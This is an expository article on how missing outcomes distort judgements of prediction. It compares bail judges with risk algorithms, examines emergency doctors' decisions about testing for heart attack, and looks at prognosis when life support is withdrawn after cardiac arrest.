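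The clearest mistakes all concerned defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk. For defendants in the middle, every judge's decisions passed the test. The judges who failed had underreacted to risk, treating very risky and very safe defendants as more alike than they were. It is surprising that judges did worst on the cases that look easiest.

How much an algorithm could help depends on which decisions judges get wrong. Rambachan estimated the effect of replacing the judges who failed the test with an algorithm. The score for each option combined failures to appear with the number of people detained, and Rambachan used the worst score consistent with the data. Automating only the decisions at the extremes was never worse than leaving them to the judges, and it improved the score by up to 20%. Automating all of these judges' decisions could make the score up to 25% worse, depending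 on how much weight each kind of error received. Both results describe New York before 2019, when the state changed the rules on when judges may set bail.

### When judges override an algorithm

In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges receive an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to detain a defendant. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as prior convictions and age at first arrest, and recommends detention for defendants in the highest of six risk categories. Judges are free to ignore the recommendation, and between 2016 and 2020 they detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those whom it recommended detaining.

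These judges generally make their decision before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing usually lasts less than five minutes, and the defendant attends by video. The report contains the risk scores and facts that the algorithm does not use, such as whether the defendant is homeless and whether a court officer has noted a threat to a victim.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, because judges might override a recommendation just because they want to release more people than the algorithm's designers did. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated the misconduct rate that would have resulted from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Any difference between that estimate and the actual rate among defendants the judge released comes from disagreement about who is risky.

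On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. A more sophisticated algorithm would have outperformed about 95% of the judges.

The estimates also suggest how many of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released. Extending the line to 100% release gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants, compared with 15.9% among those whom judges released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a rate of only about 9% among those they detained. This estimate is rough because the detained group is small, so a modest error in the 14.7% changes it a lot. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.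 Even at 20%, four in five detentions would have been false refusals, and judges would hardly have distinguished the people they jailed from those they released.

The results did not depend much on which kind of misconduct the study counted. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the kinds that it counted, but they might care more about violence than about missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only failures to appear, only new arrests or only violent offences. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The share was at least 74% in every group they examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge.

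About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was not just luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. The study could not reliably rate individual judges, so its "high-skill" group consists of those who were less than 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, and probably includes some who were worse. Former police officers were less likely to be in this group, which was the only statistically significant difference in background. Years of experience made no detectable difference.

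The high-skill and low-skill judges treated the algorithm's inputs almost identically and overrode its recommendations equally often, but they used other information differently. The high-skill judges did better than a model that imitated their decisions from the recorded facts, so the additional information must have helped them. The low-skill judges did worse than the model that imitated them, as the New York judges had.

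The written reports show some of the low-skill judges' mistakes. These judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release defendants who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, although that accusation did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, which requires predicting what the defendant can afford as well. In a survey, low-skill judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

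Judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After judges heard the case of someone arrested for murder or another very serious violent crime while free awaiting trial, their release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts before returning to normal. Such cases are rare, and a different judge had usually released the defendant, so they provide almost no evidence about the next defendant. The additional detentions had no detectable effect on the misconduct rate. Release rates fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and did not change among high-skill judges, although by a rough calculation the difference between the two groups is just short of statistically significant.

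### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The evidence so far comes from comparing judges who happened to receive similar cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether a judge would see a risk assessment called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will fail to appear in court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying anything.

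Random assignment makes it possible to compare error rates even though some outcomes are missing. Take a group of 100 defendants in which T people would misbehave if released on a signature bond. Suppose the judge imposes cash bail on D of them, and F of the others misbehave. The F people are false approvals. The people given cash bail must include the other T − F who would have misbehaved, so the remaining D − (T − F) are false refusals. The total number of errors is therefore

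F + D − (T − F) = 2F + D − T.

Nobody knows T, but random assignment makes it the same on average with and without the PSA, so it cancels out of the comparison. The same formula works for judges A and B, with detention in place of cash bail. A makes 42.4 − T errors and B makes 52 − T, so A makes 9.6 fewer, whatever the detained defendants would have done. This comparison treats both kinds of error as equally bad.

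The trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the PSA agreed with its recommendation about 75% of the time, compared with 70% for judges who did not see it. Seeing the PSA did not change judges' error rate.

The trial had no group of cases that the PSA decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. They still found that the PSA's recommendations were significantly worse than the judges' decisions at classifying defendants by their risk of failing to appear and of violent crime, mainly because the PSA recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. In a 2024 analysis, they found that a large language model also did worse than the judges.

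### What could reconcile the results

| Study | Place | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | New York City | Judges and a machine-learning model, at equal detention rates | Model better |
| Rambachan and Ludwig | New York City | Each judge and any consistent standard | At least 20% of judges mispredicted |
| Angelova and colleagues | Mid-Atlantic city | Judges and a points-based algorithm, at equal release rates | 90% of judges worse |
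| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Dane County | Judges with and without the PSA, and the PSA's own recommendations | No improvement from the PSA, and its recommendations worse than judges |

Part of the conflict probably comes from how the studies treated strictness. In New York and the mid-Atlantic city, the researchers set the algorithm to release as many people as the judges did, so the two differed only in which defendants they released. In Dane County, the researchers used the PSA's recommendations unchanged. Among cases in which the judge did not see the PSA, it recommended cash bail in 36.5%, while judges imposed it in 25.2%. A stricter rule makes more false refusals even when it ranks people well. The PSA might therefore rank defendants as well as the judges do and still do worse in the comparison because its threshold for recommending cash bail was too low.

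The tools also differ. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model on hundreds of thousands of local cases, and the mid-Atlantic city developed its points system using data on its own defendants. Fitting the tool to local defendants probably matters more than using a sophisticated model. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the points system with the kind of model used in the New York study, misconduct fell by only another 0.4 percentage points.

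Judges may also have aims that the studies did not measure. The formula behind the PSA's recommendations accounts for a county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct, and a judge in the same county may weigh those differently. Some defendants given cash bail pay it and go home, so cash bail is not equivalent to detention. Dane County may also have better judges. About one in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city outperformed its algorithm, and a trial in a single county cannot show how typical its judges are.

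The most likely reason seeing the PSA made so little difference is that judges rarely changed their decisions because of it. Their agreement with its recommendations rose by only about 5.6 percentage points, so even a very accurate tool would have prevented few errors. The simulated gains in New York, by contrast, assume that judges always follow the model's recommendations.

Recommendations can influence decisions more elsewhere, but not necessarily by improving predictions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone on official advice may, for example, expect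 less blame if the release goes badly.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons between judges and algorithms have given mixed results, and that the tools in use have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite a review of six pretrial tools in which the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, which is better than chance but far from perfect. Very few studies report whether the tools are well calibrated. In a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, risk assessment was associated with slightly less imprisonment and slightly less reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, an algorithm's recommendations influenced sentencing less over time.

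New York City has since introduced a new tool, which Ludwig's research centre helped to build. On recent cases, it recommended releasing about 84% of both Black and white defendants. The old tool would have recommended releasing 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. Ludwig and colleagues reported in 2024 that the formal evaluation was still in progress, and warned that past records cannot show how judges will respond to a new tool.

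Better feedback might help judges more than better advice. In one laboratory study, people without legal training predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial algorithm, but they learned immediately after each prediction whether they had been right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this feedback explains the result, because people were considerably less accurate in studies without it. Bail judges could get this feedback only about the defendants they release.

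## Emergency doctors and the patients they did not test for heart attack

In emergency medicine, testing for a heart attack means looking for a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. A blockage can cause mild symptoms, such as nausea, shortness of breath or a squeezing feeling in the chest, but so can acid reflux or a strained muscle. A doctor who suspects a blockage first orders two cheap tests. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Neither can confirm a blockage. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays. It costs about $28,000 and carries a small risk of stroke. Some patients first have a stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise and costs about $4,000. A cardiologist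 who finds a blockage usually opens it with a small metal tube called a stent.

Deciding not to test a patient leaves any blocked artery untreated, whereas jailing a defendant prevents the misconduct that the judge feared. If the doctor was wrong, the patient may come back with a heart attack or die at home. Nobody learns what the test would have found, but the patient's later health is partial evidence of it, because it depends partly on whether an artery was blocked.

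In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019), Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for this trace in the records of a large, highly ranked US hospital. The 2023 revision covers 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients between 2010 and 2015. They left out patients aged 80 or over and those with illnesses such as advanced cancer, who might be too frail for treatment. They kept patients with apparently unrelated complaints, because a blocked artery can cause unexpected symptoms. According to their 2021 appendix, 4 of the 1,069 patients treated for a blockage had come in with a foot or ankle complaint, and 2 with a nosebleed.

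Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterization in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients received a stent or bypass surgery, a percentage Mullainathan and Obermeyer call the yield of testing. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the yield from 16,405 variables available when the patient arrived, including past diagnoses, earlier laboratory results and the main symptom. They checked the model on the quarter of patients they had kept out of the training data.

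### Tests that found little

Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimated that testing cost an average of $89,714 for each year of life gained, assuming that prompt treatment removes a quarter of the harm from a blockage. That is well below $150,000, a common limit for good value, but the figure varied widely between patients. The table divides the tested patients into fifths by predicted risk. Its last column gives the percentage of all visits at each level of risk in which doctors ordered a test.

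| Predicted risk | Yield | Cost per year of life gained | Visits with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

At a limit of $150,000 per year of life gained, doctors could have skipped 62% of their tests. This is the study's firmest result, because every test in the calculation has a known outcome. Testing the three lowest-risk fifths of patients still costs more than the limit if treatment removes 30% of the harm instead of 25%. The calculation leaves out any benefit of a negative result, such as helping a doctor look elsewhere for the cause of the symptoms. Much of the waste came from stress tests, which cost more than $450,000 per year gained even in the highest-risk fifth.

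### What happened to the untested patients

Doctors did not test most of the patients in the highest-risk group, but this doesn't prove they made a mistake, because they could see how patients looked and hear what they said, and the model didn't have this information. If the model's predictions were right for untested patients, doctors would have missed 2,738 treatable blockages in the held-out data and found 266, a miss rate of about 91%. But studies from before testing became widespread found miss rates of between 2% and 11%.

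ECGs explain part of this gap. The main model did not use them because many patients never have one. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added ECG recordings for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients, and for every untested patient in the highest-risk group. Doctors also used the ECG well. Among patients with the same predicted risk, they were more likely to test those with one especially suspicious pattern, and the yield among those patients was 25 percentage points higher.

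Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the model only to choose which groups to examine, and then checked what happened to the patients within 30 days. They counted heart attacks confirmed by a troponin test, cardiac arrests and dangerous heart rhythms, and deaths. Widely used clinical rules recommend testing when more than 2% of similar patients would have such an event. Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had one. The rate was 15.6% among untested patients whose predicted risk matched that of the top tenth of tested patients, and 6.8% among those who matched the next tenth.

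These two groups are small, with roughly 90 and 450 visits in the held-out data, so the 15.6% rate represents only about 14 events. The combined rate for the two groups was 8.3%, compared with 5.9% in the 2021 appendix, and both are clearly above 2%.

Later events are an imperfect substitute for the missing test. Many people with an untreated blockage have no event within 30 days, and the hospital's records don't show heart attacks treated elsewhere, such as at the large unaffiliated hospital two blocks away. But the count also includes deaths from any cause, and some heart attacks may have come from blockages that formed after the visit. Unrelated deaths can't account for the whole result, because 4.9% of untested patients in the highest-risk quarter had a diagnosed heart attack, cardiac arrest or dangerous heart rhythm.

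Doctors might also have recognised the danger but decided that the patient was too frail for treatment. To check this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at patients who did not receive one of two cheap checks, an ECG or a troponin test. Doctors order these for almost anyone they suspect of having a heart problem, however frail. In the highest-risk quarter of patients, 19% had neither an ECG nor one of the main tests, and 4.3% of this group had an adverse event. Similarly, 41% had neither a troponin test nor one of the main tests, and 6.6% of them had an event. The troponin result is more reliable, because the appendix gives the rate for patients without an ECG as 4.2% with a standard error of 1.9 points, which is too uncertain to rule out a true rate of 2%.

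### Shifts that test more and shifts that test less

The study also includes a natural experiment like the comparison of lenient and strict judges. Triage nurses see patients first, and what they notice and pass on can affect whether a doctor orders a test. Testing rates therefore vary from shift to shift, and patients don't choose their shift according to who is working. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared 123,289 patients across 3,951 shifts, adjusting for the hour, day and season. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, race, income and risk factors for heart disease.

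On average, arriving on a high-testing shift had no detectable effect on patients' heart problems or deaths over the following year. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, mortality was about 2.5 percentage points (about a third) lower for those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts than for those who arrived on the lowest-testing ones.

That effect seems too large for testing alone to explain. The study's widest reported gap in testing among the riskiest patients is between 5.8% on low-testing shifts and 32.3% on high-testing shifts. If 43% of the 26.5 additional tests per 100 patients led to treatment, about 11 more patients would be treated. The study's cost calculations assume that a fifth of heart attacks are fatal and that treatment prevents a quarter of the harm. On those assumptions, the additional treatments would save about 0.6 lives per 100 patients instead of 2.5.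 The estimate of 2.5 is imprecise and probably compatible with an effect that small, and high-testing shifts may also have provided better care in other ways. The experiment is good evidence that some high-risk patients needed more testing, but it does not reliably show how many lives more testing would save.

The number of missing tests is also uncertain. Mullainathan and Obermeyer put it at 15.6% to 99.5% of the tests doctors already perform, depending on the assumptions. In his talk *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (2023), Obermeyer preferred an estimate near the bottom of that range. He said that for every 100 current tests, doctors should keep 38 and add 16 for patients they now leave untested.

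### Why caution and incentives cannot explain both errors

Economists have usually blamed excessive testing on incentives, because hospitals earn money from tests. Fear of missing a heart attack could have the same effect. Mullainathan and Obermeyer use a simple model to separate these explanations from errors of prediction. Let b be the true probability that a patient has a blockage, C the cost of a test, and V the value of testing someone who has one. Ignoring false positives, a doctor should test when

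b > C/V.

A real doctor acts on an estimate, h, and may gain some private benefit, ν, from testing, such as a fee. That doctor tests when

h > (C − ν)/V.

If a doctor estimates risk accurately, a private benefit from testing only lowers the level of risk at which the doctor orders a test. The doctor then tests some patients who don't need it, but still tests everyone who does. Pressure to save money would raise that level and cause missed heart attacks, but it would not lead the doctor to test low-risk patients. A doctor who tests low-risk patients and also fails to test high-risk ones must therefore be wrong about who is at risk.

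Low-testing shifts cut tests for the highest-risk and lowest-risk patients by almost the same proportion. They tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on high-testing shifts, a reduction of 87%. For the highest-risk patients, the reduction was 82%. If doctors who test sparingly judged risk accurately, they would cut tests for low-risk patients first. The pattern is therefore evidence against the possibility that doctors predict risk accurately and differ only in how readily they test, with some ordering the wasteful tests and others missing the heart attacks.

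The same thing happens at weekends, when many hospitals do not staff their testing laboratories. In a national sample of Medicare patients, those who arrived on a Friday or Saturday, when the usual next-day test would fall on a weekend, were 18% less likely to be tested. Testing fell about as much for the highest-risk patients as for the lowest-risk ones. Paying doctors to test less would therefore probably prevent some tests that save lives.

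### Too few variables and too much chest pain

Mullainathan and Obermeyer identify two likely errors in the doctors' predictions. One is relying on too simple a model of risk. They built statistical models that predicted risk using different numbers of variables. The model with 224 variables best predicted test results, but the model with only 49 most closely matched the doctors' decisions about whom to test. The extra information in the larger model helped predict who had a blockage, but had no detectable relationship with whom doctors tested. Doctors seem to use a limited set of facts fairly well and to neglect many others that matter little individually but a lot together. Earlier research had suggested the opposite, that human judgment is too complicated and therefore worse than a formula.

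The other error is giving too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to receive a test. Chest pain does indicate a higher risk, and 691 of the 1,069 treated patients had reported it as their main symptom. But people often confuse how typical a symptom is of a disease with how likely the disease is, a bias that psychologists call representativeness. Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe the perceived probability of a blockage B, given a symptom M, as

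Pr(B | M) × g(Pr(M | B) / Pr(M | no B)),

where g increases with the ratio in brackets. The first term is the correct probability, and the second inflates it for symptoms that are much more common in people with a blockage. The ratio is about 9 for chest pain and 2 for shortness of breath, but only 0.3 for dizziness and 0.1 for abdominal pain. Doctors were more likely to test patients with high-ratio symptoms than their predicted risk justified. They gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs such as blood pressure, which are harder to take in at a glance.

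Some of this apparent bias could come from selective labels. When doctors test a patient who has no chest pain, something else has usually alarmed them. A model trained on tested patients may therefore overestimate the risk of untested patients without chest pain. Doctors could then seem to have neglected patients they were right not to test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe their evidence on the causes of the errors as suggestive, which seems right. The evidence that doctors made errors is stronger, because it includes what later happened to the patients.

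More experienced doctors tested slightly less and matched their tests to risk slightly better. This is only a correlation, but in the mid-Atlantic bail study, experience made no detectable difference. Emergency doctors may learn more than bail judges because they see the results of their tests and sometimes hear about a heart attack they missed.

### Replication and trials

Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated the main analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients nationwide. They classified 53% of tests as poor value and estimated that the missing tests amounted to at least 18% of the number performed. Among the highest-risk untested patients, 3.8% were diagnosed with a heart attack or dangerous heart rhythm within 30 days, and another 1.5% died. The insurance records contain no ECGs or laboratory results, so this replication is stronger evidence of wasteful tests than of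 missed heart attacks.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, a 2026 study that Obermeyer co-wrote, shows that a model trained on tested patients can do worse than guessing on untested ones. The study trained three models to predict from an ECG whether a catheterized patient would need a stent or bypass. Among catheterized patients, the models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. Among 65,854 visits by untested patients, their AUCs for major cardiac events in the next 30 days were 0.38 to 0.48, where guessing would score 0.5.

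The likely reason is that some blockages don't show on an ECG. Doctors catheterize a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, so the models learned to associate normal-looking ECGs with disease. Models trained to recognise kinds of heart attack that tend to show on an ECG had AUCs of about 0.7 among the same untested patients. The earlier study's model seems to have avoided such a reversal, since adverse events among untested patients became more common as its predicted risk rose. That model also used information about adverse events in untested patients, which may have helped.

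RAPIDx AI, a trial in 12 Australian hospitals, tested AI software that helps emergency doctors assess patients with suspected heart problems (European Society of Cardiology, 2024). The software did not reduce cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks or unplanned readmissions within six months, but it did lead to more appropriate use of coronary angiography, the X-ray examination performed during catheterization. This is some evidence that better predictions can improve the choice of whom to test.

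Doctors may also ignore the advice. ReachMD describes MARS-ED, a Dutch trial of a risk score for emergency patients in general. The score predicted outcomes well, with an AUC of 0.84, but changed the treatment plan for only 1 of 644 patients. Doctors saw the score after making their own assessment and preliminary plan, which may have made them less willing to reconsider.

An alert that singles out a few patients may have more influence. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a trial in which software warned doctors about patients with high-risk ECGs. Among those patients, 0.2% died of cardiac causes, compared with 2.4% of similar patients whose doctors received no alert. This was a secondary result with a wide margin of error, and the researchers could not fully explain how the alerts saved lives. The alerts covered cardiac risk in general, so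 the trial does not show whether doctors had been wrong to withhold a test for heart attack. The NBER, a US economic research organisation, describes a planned randomized trial called HeartSpot that will study that decision more directly by giving emergency departments an AI model's predictions about whom to test.

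## Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

When someone's heart stops, the brain runs short of oxygen. Doctors can sometimes restart the heart, but many patients stay in a coma. An intensive care team keeps them alive while it tries to predict whether they will wake up. If the team expects a very poor recovery, it may withdraw life support after talking to the family. According to the American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025), a guideline on care after cardiac arrest, most deaths from brain injury in these patients happen after life support is withdrawn.

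The unexecuted action here is continuing treatment. Some of the emergency patients whom doctors did not test for a heart attack came back with one, which revealed the mistake. Withdrawing life support rules out that kind of discovery, because a patient who would have woken the following week is dead. Bail records are missing the outcome for a detained defendant, whereas the hospital's records contain the death that the doctors predicted.

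### How a forecast makes itself come true

Suppose doctors predict from a test result that a patient will not recover. They and the family therefore agree to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. A researcher who later studies the test counts this death as a correct prediction. This makes the test look more accurate, so other doctors rely on it more when deciding whether to continue treatment.

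A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. A hospital has 100 comatose patients, and 40 of them have a bad test result. If treatment continued for everyone, 8 of those 40 and 30 of the other 60 would recover. The test's false-positive rate, the share of recovering patients for whom it wrongly predicts a poor outcome, is therefore 8/38, or 21%. If doctors instead withdraw life support from 35 of the 40, including 7 of the 8 who would have recovered, the hospital records 31 recoveries, only one of them after a bad result, and the false-positive rate appears to be 3%. If they withdrew support from all 40, the rate would appear to be zero, regardless of how accurate the test was.

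Doctors learn from the same misleading record. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, argue that each death after a withdrawal strengthens doctors' belief that the patient's prognosis was poor. They also cite research suggesting that simply warning doctors about such biases does not work.

Researchers have no satisfactory way to classify deaths that follow the withdrawal of life support. Counting them all as poor outcomes assumes that the doctors were never wrong. Leaving them out makes the remaining patients unrepresentative, because doctors withdraw support from the patients who look worst. Counting them all as possible recoveries produces a range too wide to be useful. In the hospital data that Elmer and colleagues studied, the share of patients who could have had a good outcome is anywhere from 26% to 86%.

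### Thirty-eight experts review the deaths

Elmer and colleagues tried to narrow that range by asking experts what would have happened if treatment had continued. They used the records of 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation and were treated at a single centre in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 either left hospital still unresponsive or met the criteria for brain death. The other 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. This group includes 564 patients who died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, because doctors may have held back some treatments, such as dialysis, from them too.

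The 38 experts came from several countries and had treated many such patients, published on the subject or led large trials. Groups of three or four met in one-hour video calls, looked at the original brain scans and recordings, and could ask for more details from the medical record. Each expert then independently rated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive on a seven-level scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not".

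In 913 cases (63.8%), at least one expert thought the patient had at least a 1% chance of recovery. The number falls quickly if the threshold is higher or the experts must agree.

| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought so | Every expert thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

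The 63.8% figure depends on the most optimistic expert in each group, so it would probably have been higher with larger groups. The median estimate was below 1%. If each of the 913 patients had exactly a 1% chance, about nine would have recovered with continued treatment. Elmer and colleagues chose the 1% threshold because medical professionals in an earlier international survey considered it clinically relevant. They do not claim that the withdrawals were wrong. A family may reasonably refuse weeks of intensive care for a small chance of recovery, especially since "recovery" here includes patients who are conscious but dependent on others.

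The experts often disagreed with one another. In 686 cases (47.9%), some put the chance below 1% and others put it at 1% or more. Their answers were at least two levels apart in 45.7% of cases, for example "trivial" (up to 1%) and "small" (5% to 10%), and at least three levels apart in 18.9%. Even so, the experts typically described themselves as very certain.

No one can say which of them were right or calculate a Brier score for the experts' estimates, because the experts, like the original doctors, were predicting the result of treatment that never took place. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and they had developed their expertise without feedback on such cases. Experts who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than the others. They may have shared its doctors' pessimism, or the outsiders may have been less sure how to read its records.

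Elmer and colleagues ran two checks. First, they mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. The median estimate for these patients was above 50%, and no estimate was below the "good chance" level of 25% to 50%. This shows that the experts could recognise patients who were doing well, but not whether they could pick out possible recoveries among patients who looked bad, which is harder. Second, experts rated 34 cases again at least a year later and usually gave the same answer, though they could have been wrong both times.

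### Patients whose treatment continued

A better test of the forecasts requires patients who stay on life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 such patients at eight German hospitals. All were still comatose three days after the arrest, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, ranging from no symptoms to moderate disability. The other 68 were dead or more severely disabled.

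The study examined four signs that guidelines treat as evidence of a poor outcome. The first is the absence of reflexes when a doctor shines a light into the pupils or touches the surface of the eye. The second is a highly abnormal electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The third is the absence of a signal in the cortex when doctors stimulate a nerve in the wrist (a test of somatosensory evoked potentials). The fourth is a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase (NSE), a protein that damaged nerve cells release.

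| Sign of a poor outcome | False positives among patients who recovered, days 1–7 | False positives by day 14 | Share of poor outcomes detected by day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 25% |
| Highly abnormal EEG | 2 of 19 (11%) | 0 of 20 | 44% |
| No evoked potentials | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| High NSE | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 | 10% |

A family would probably want to know how many patients with a given finding had a good outcome. Of the 24 patients who had no reflexes in the first week, 5 (21%) had a good outcome, as did 2 of the 18 patients with a highly abnormal EEG.

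A 2026 review, *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, gives the usual false-positive rate as 0% for missing reflexes after 72 hours and for a highly abnormal EEG after 24 hours. The German rates for the first week are higher, as one would expect if withdrawals had hidden some errors in earlier studies. But they come from only seven false positives, and other explanations are possible. For example, Goetze and colleagues suggest that the study's manual reflex examinations may have been less reliable than measurements with an automatic device. The 0% rates are also uncertain, because finding no errors among 20 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%.

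Mistakes became rarer when doctors repeated the tests. The table uses each patient's last result in the period. Using the first result from the two weeks instead would have raised the false-positive rate from 3% to 18% for reflexes and from 0% to 10% for the EEG. Combining signs also helped. In the first week, 15 patients had at least two bad signs, and one of them recovered. By the second week, that patient no longer had any bad signs, and all 16 patients who then had two or more had a poor outcome.

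The study's main weakness is that it left out 39 patients from whom doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks. Goetze and colleagues found that these patients' test results were as bad as, or worse than, those of patients with poor outcomes. A statistical model built on the 101 patients estimated at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome for 27 of the 30 patients in the excluded group who had complete data. Goetze and colleagues take this as evidence that the doctors had not given up on patients who could have recovered.

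That argument is weaker than it looks, because the doctors knew the test results. The patients from whom they withdrew support would tend to have bad results whether or not those results were reliable. The model also had little data on the most severe cases. Evoked potentials were absent in 48% of the patients whose support was withdrawn, but in only 3 of the 61 patients in the main analysis who had a usable test by day 14. All three did badly, but three are too few to show how often patients with this result recover.

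### Comparison with Korea and Italy

In South Korea and parts of Italy, doctors rarely withdraw life support after cardiac arrest, so even patients with very bad test results usually stay on treatment. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used these patients as a comparison to estimate what would have happened to 497 patients in two international trials if they had stayed on life support. Doctors had withdrawn it more than 72 hours after the arrest, at least partly because they expected severe brain damage. The researchers matched as many of the 497 as possible with Korean or Italian patients who had the same number of bad signs and a similar overall profile, including age and the time taken to restart the heart.

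For patients with at least two bad signs, the pessimism seems to have been justified. Of the 133 matched Korean patients and 69 matched Italian patients in this group, none had a good outcome after six months. Continued treatment kept 15% of the Koreans and 25% of the Italians alive, but all of these survivors had severe disability.

When the comparison includes patients with fewer bad signs, 1 of 298 withdrawn patients had a good outcome, compared with 55 of the 298 Koreans matched to them (18%). In the Italian comparison, the numbers were 0 of 166 and 43 of 166 (26%). No one with two or more bad signs recovered, so all of these recoveries were among the other patients. The study's counts imply that about 37% of the Koreans and 46% of the Italians without two recorded bad signs had a good outcome. Among withdrawn patients with enough test results to classify, about 38% had fewer than two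 bad signs.

These estimates of the harm from withdrawing support are probably too high. A doctor who withdraws support from a patient with one bad sign may have noticed something else that isn't in the records, just as a judge may learn something in court that isn't in an algorithm's data. Matching cannot correct for that. The hospitals also differed in other ways, and Lagebrant and colleagues found matches for only 60% of the withdrawn patients in Korea and 33% in Italy.

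When Lagebrant and colleagues matched all eligible patients, including those whose treatment continued, 31% to 32% had a good outcome both in countries where doctors withdrew life support and in countries where they did not. This seems to contradict the idea that withdrawals prevent many recoveries, but the overall comparison is not very sensitive. They estimate that about 88 of the withdrawn patients would have had a good outcome with continued treatment. The two trials had 2,768 eligible patients, so 88 more recoveries would raise the overall rate by only about 3 percentage points, and other differences between the countries could easily hide an effect of that size.

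### Delay and agreement between tests

Guidelines are meant to break the loop mainly by making doctors wait and requiring more than one kind of evidence. Resuscitation Council UK, following the 2025 European guideline, advises doctors to wait at least 72 hours after the heart restarts, and to rule out lingering effects of sedatives, before reaching a conclusion. A poor outcome is then "likely" if the patient has at least two of six signs. The six are the four signs in the German study, with a lower threshold for NSE, plus prolonged muscle jerks in the first 72 hours and widespread damage on a brain scan. The American Heart Association advises waiting at least 72 hours after the patient's temperature is normal and sedation has stopped. If doctors have cooled the patient, that usually means waiting at least five days after the heart restarts.

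Waiting allows sedatives to wear off and gives some patients time to wake despite a poor prognosis. In Pittsburgh, a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake, yet a quarter of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis happened within 37 hours. In the German study, patients' first scores on a scale of responsiveness did not distinguish those who would recover from those who would not, but their best scores over two weeks did. The median best score was 17 out of 23 for patients with good outcomes and 4 for the others.

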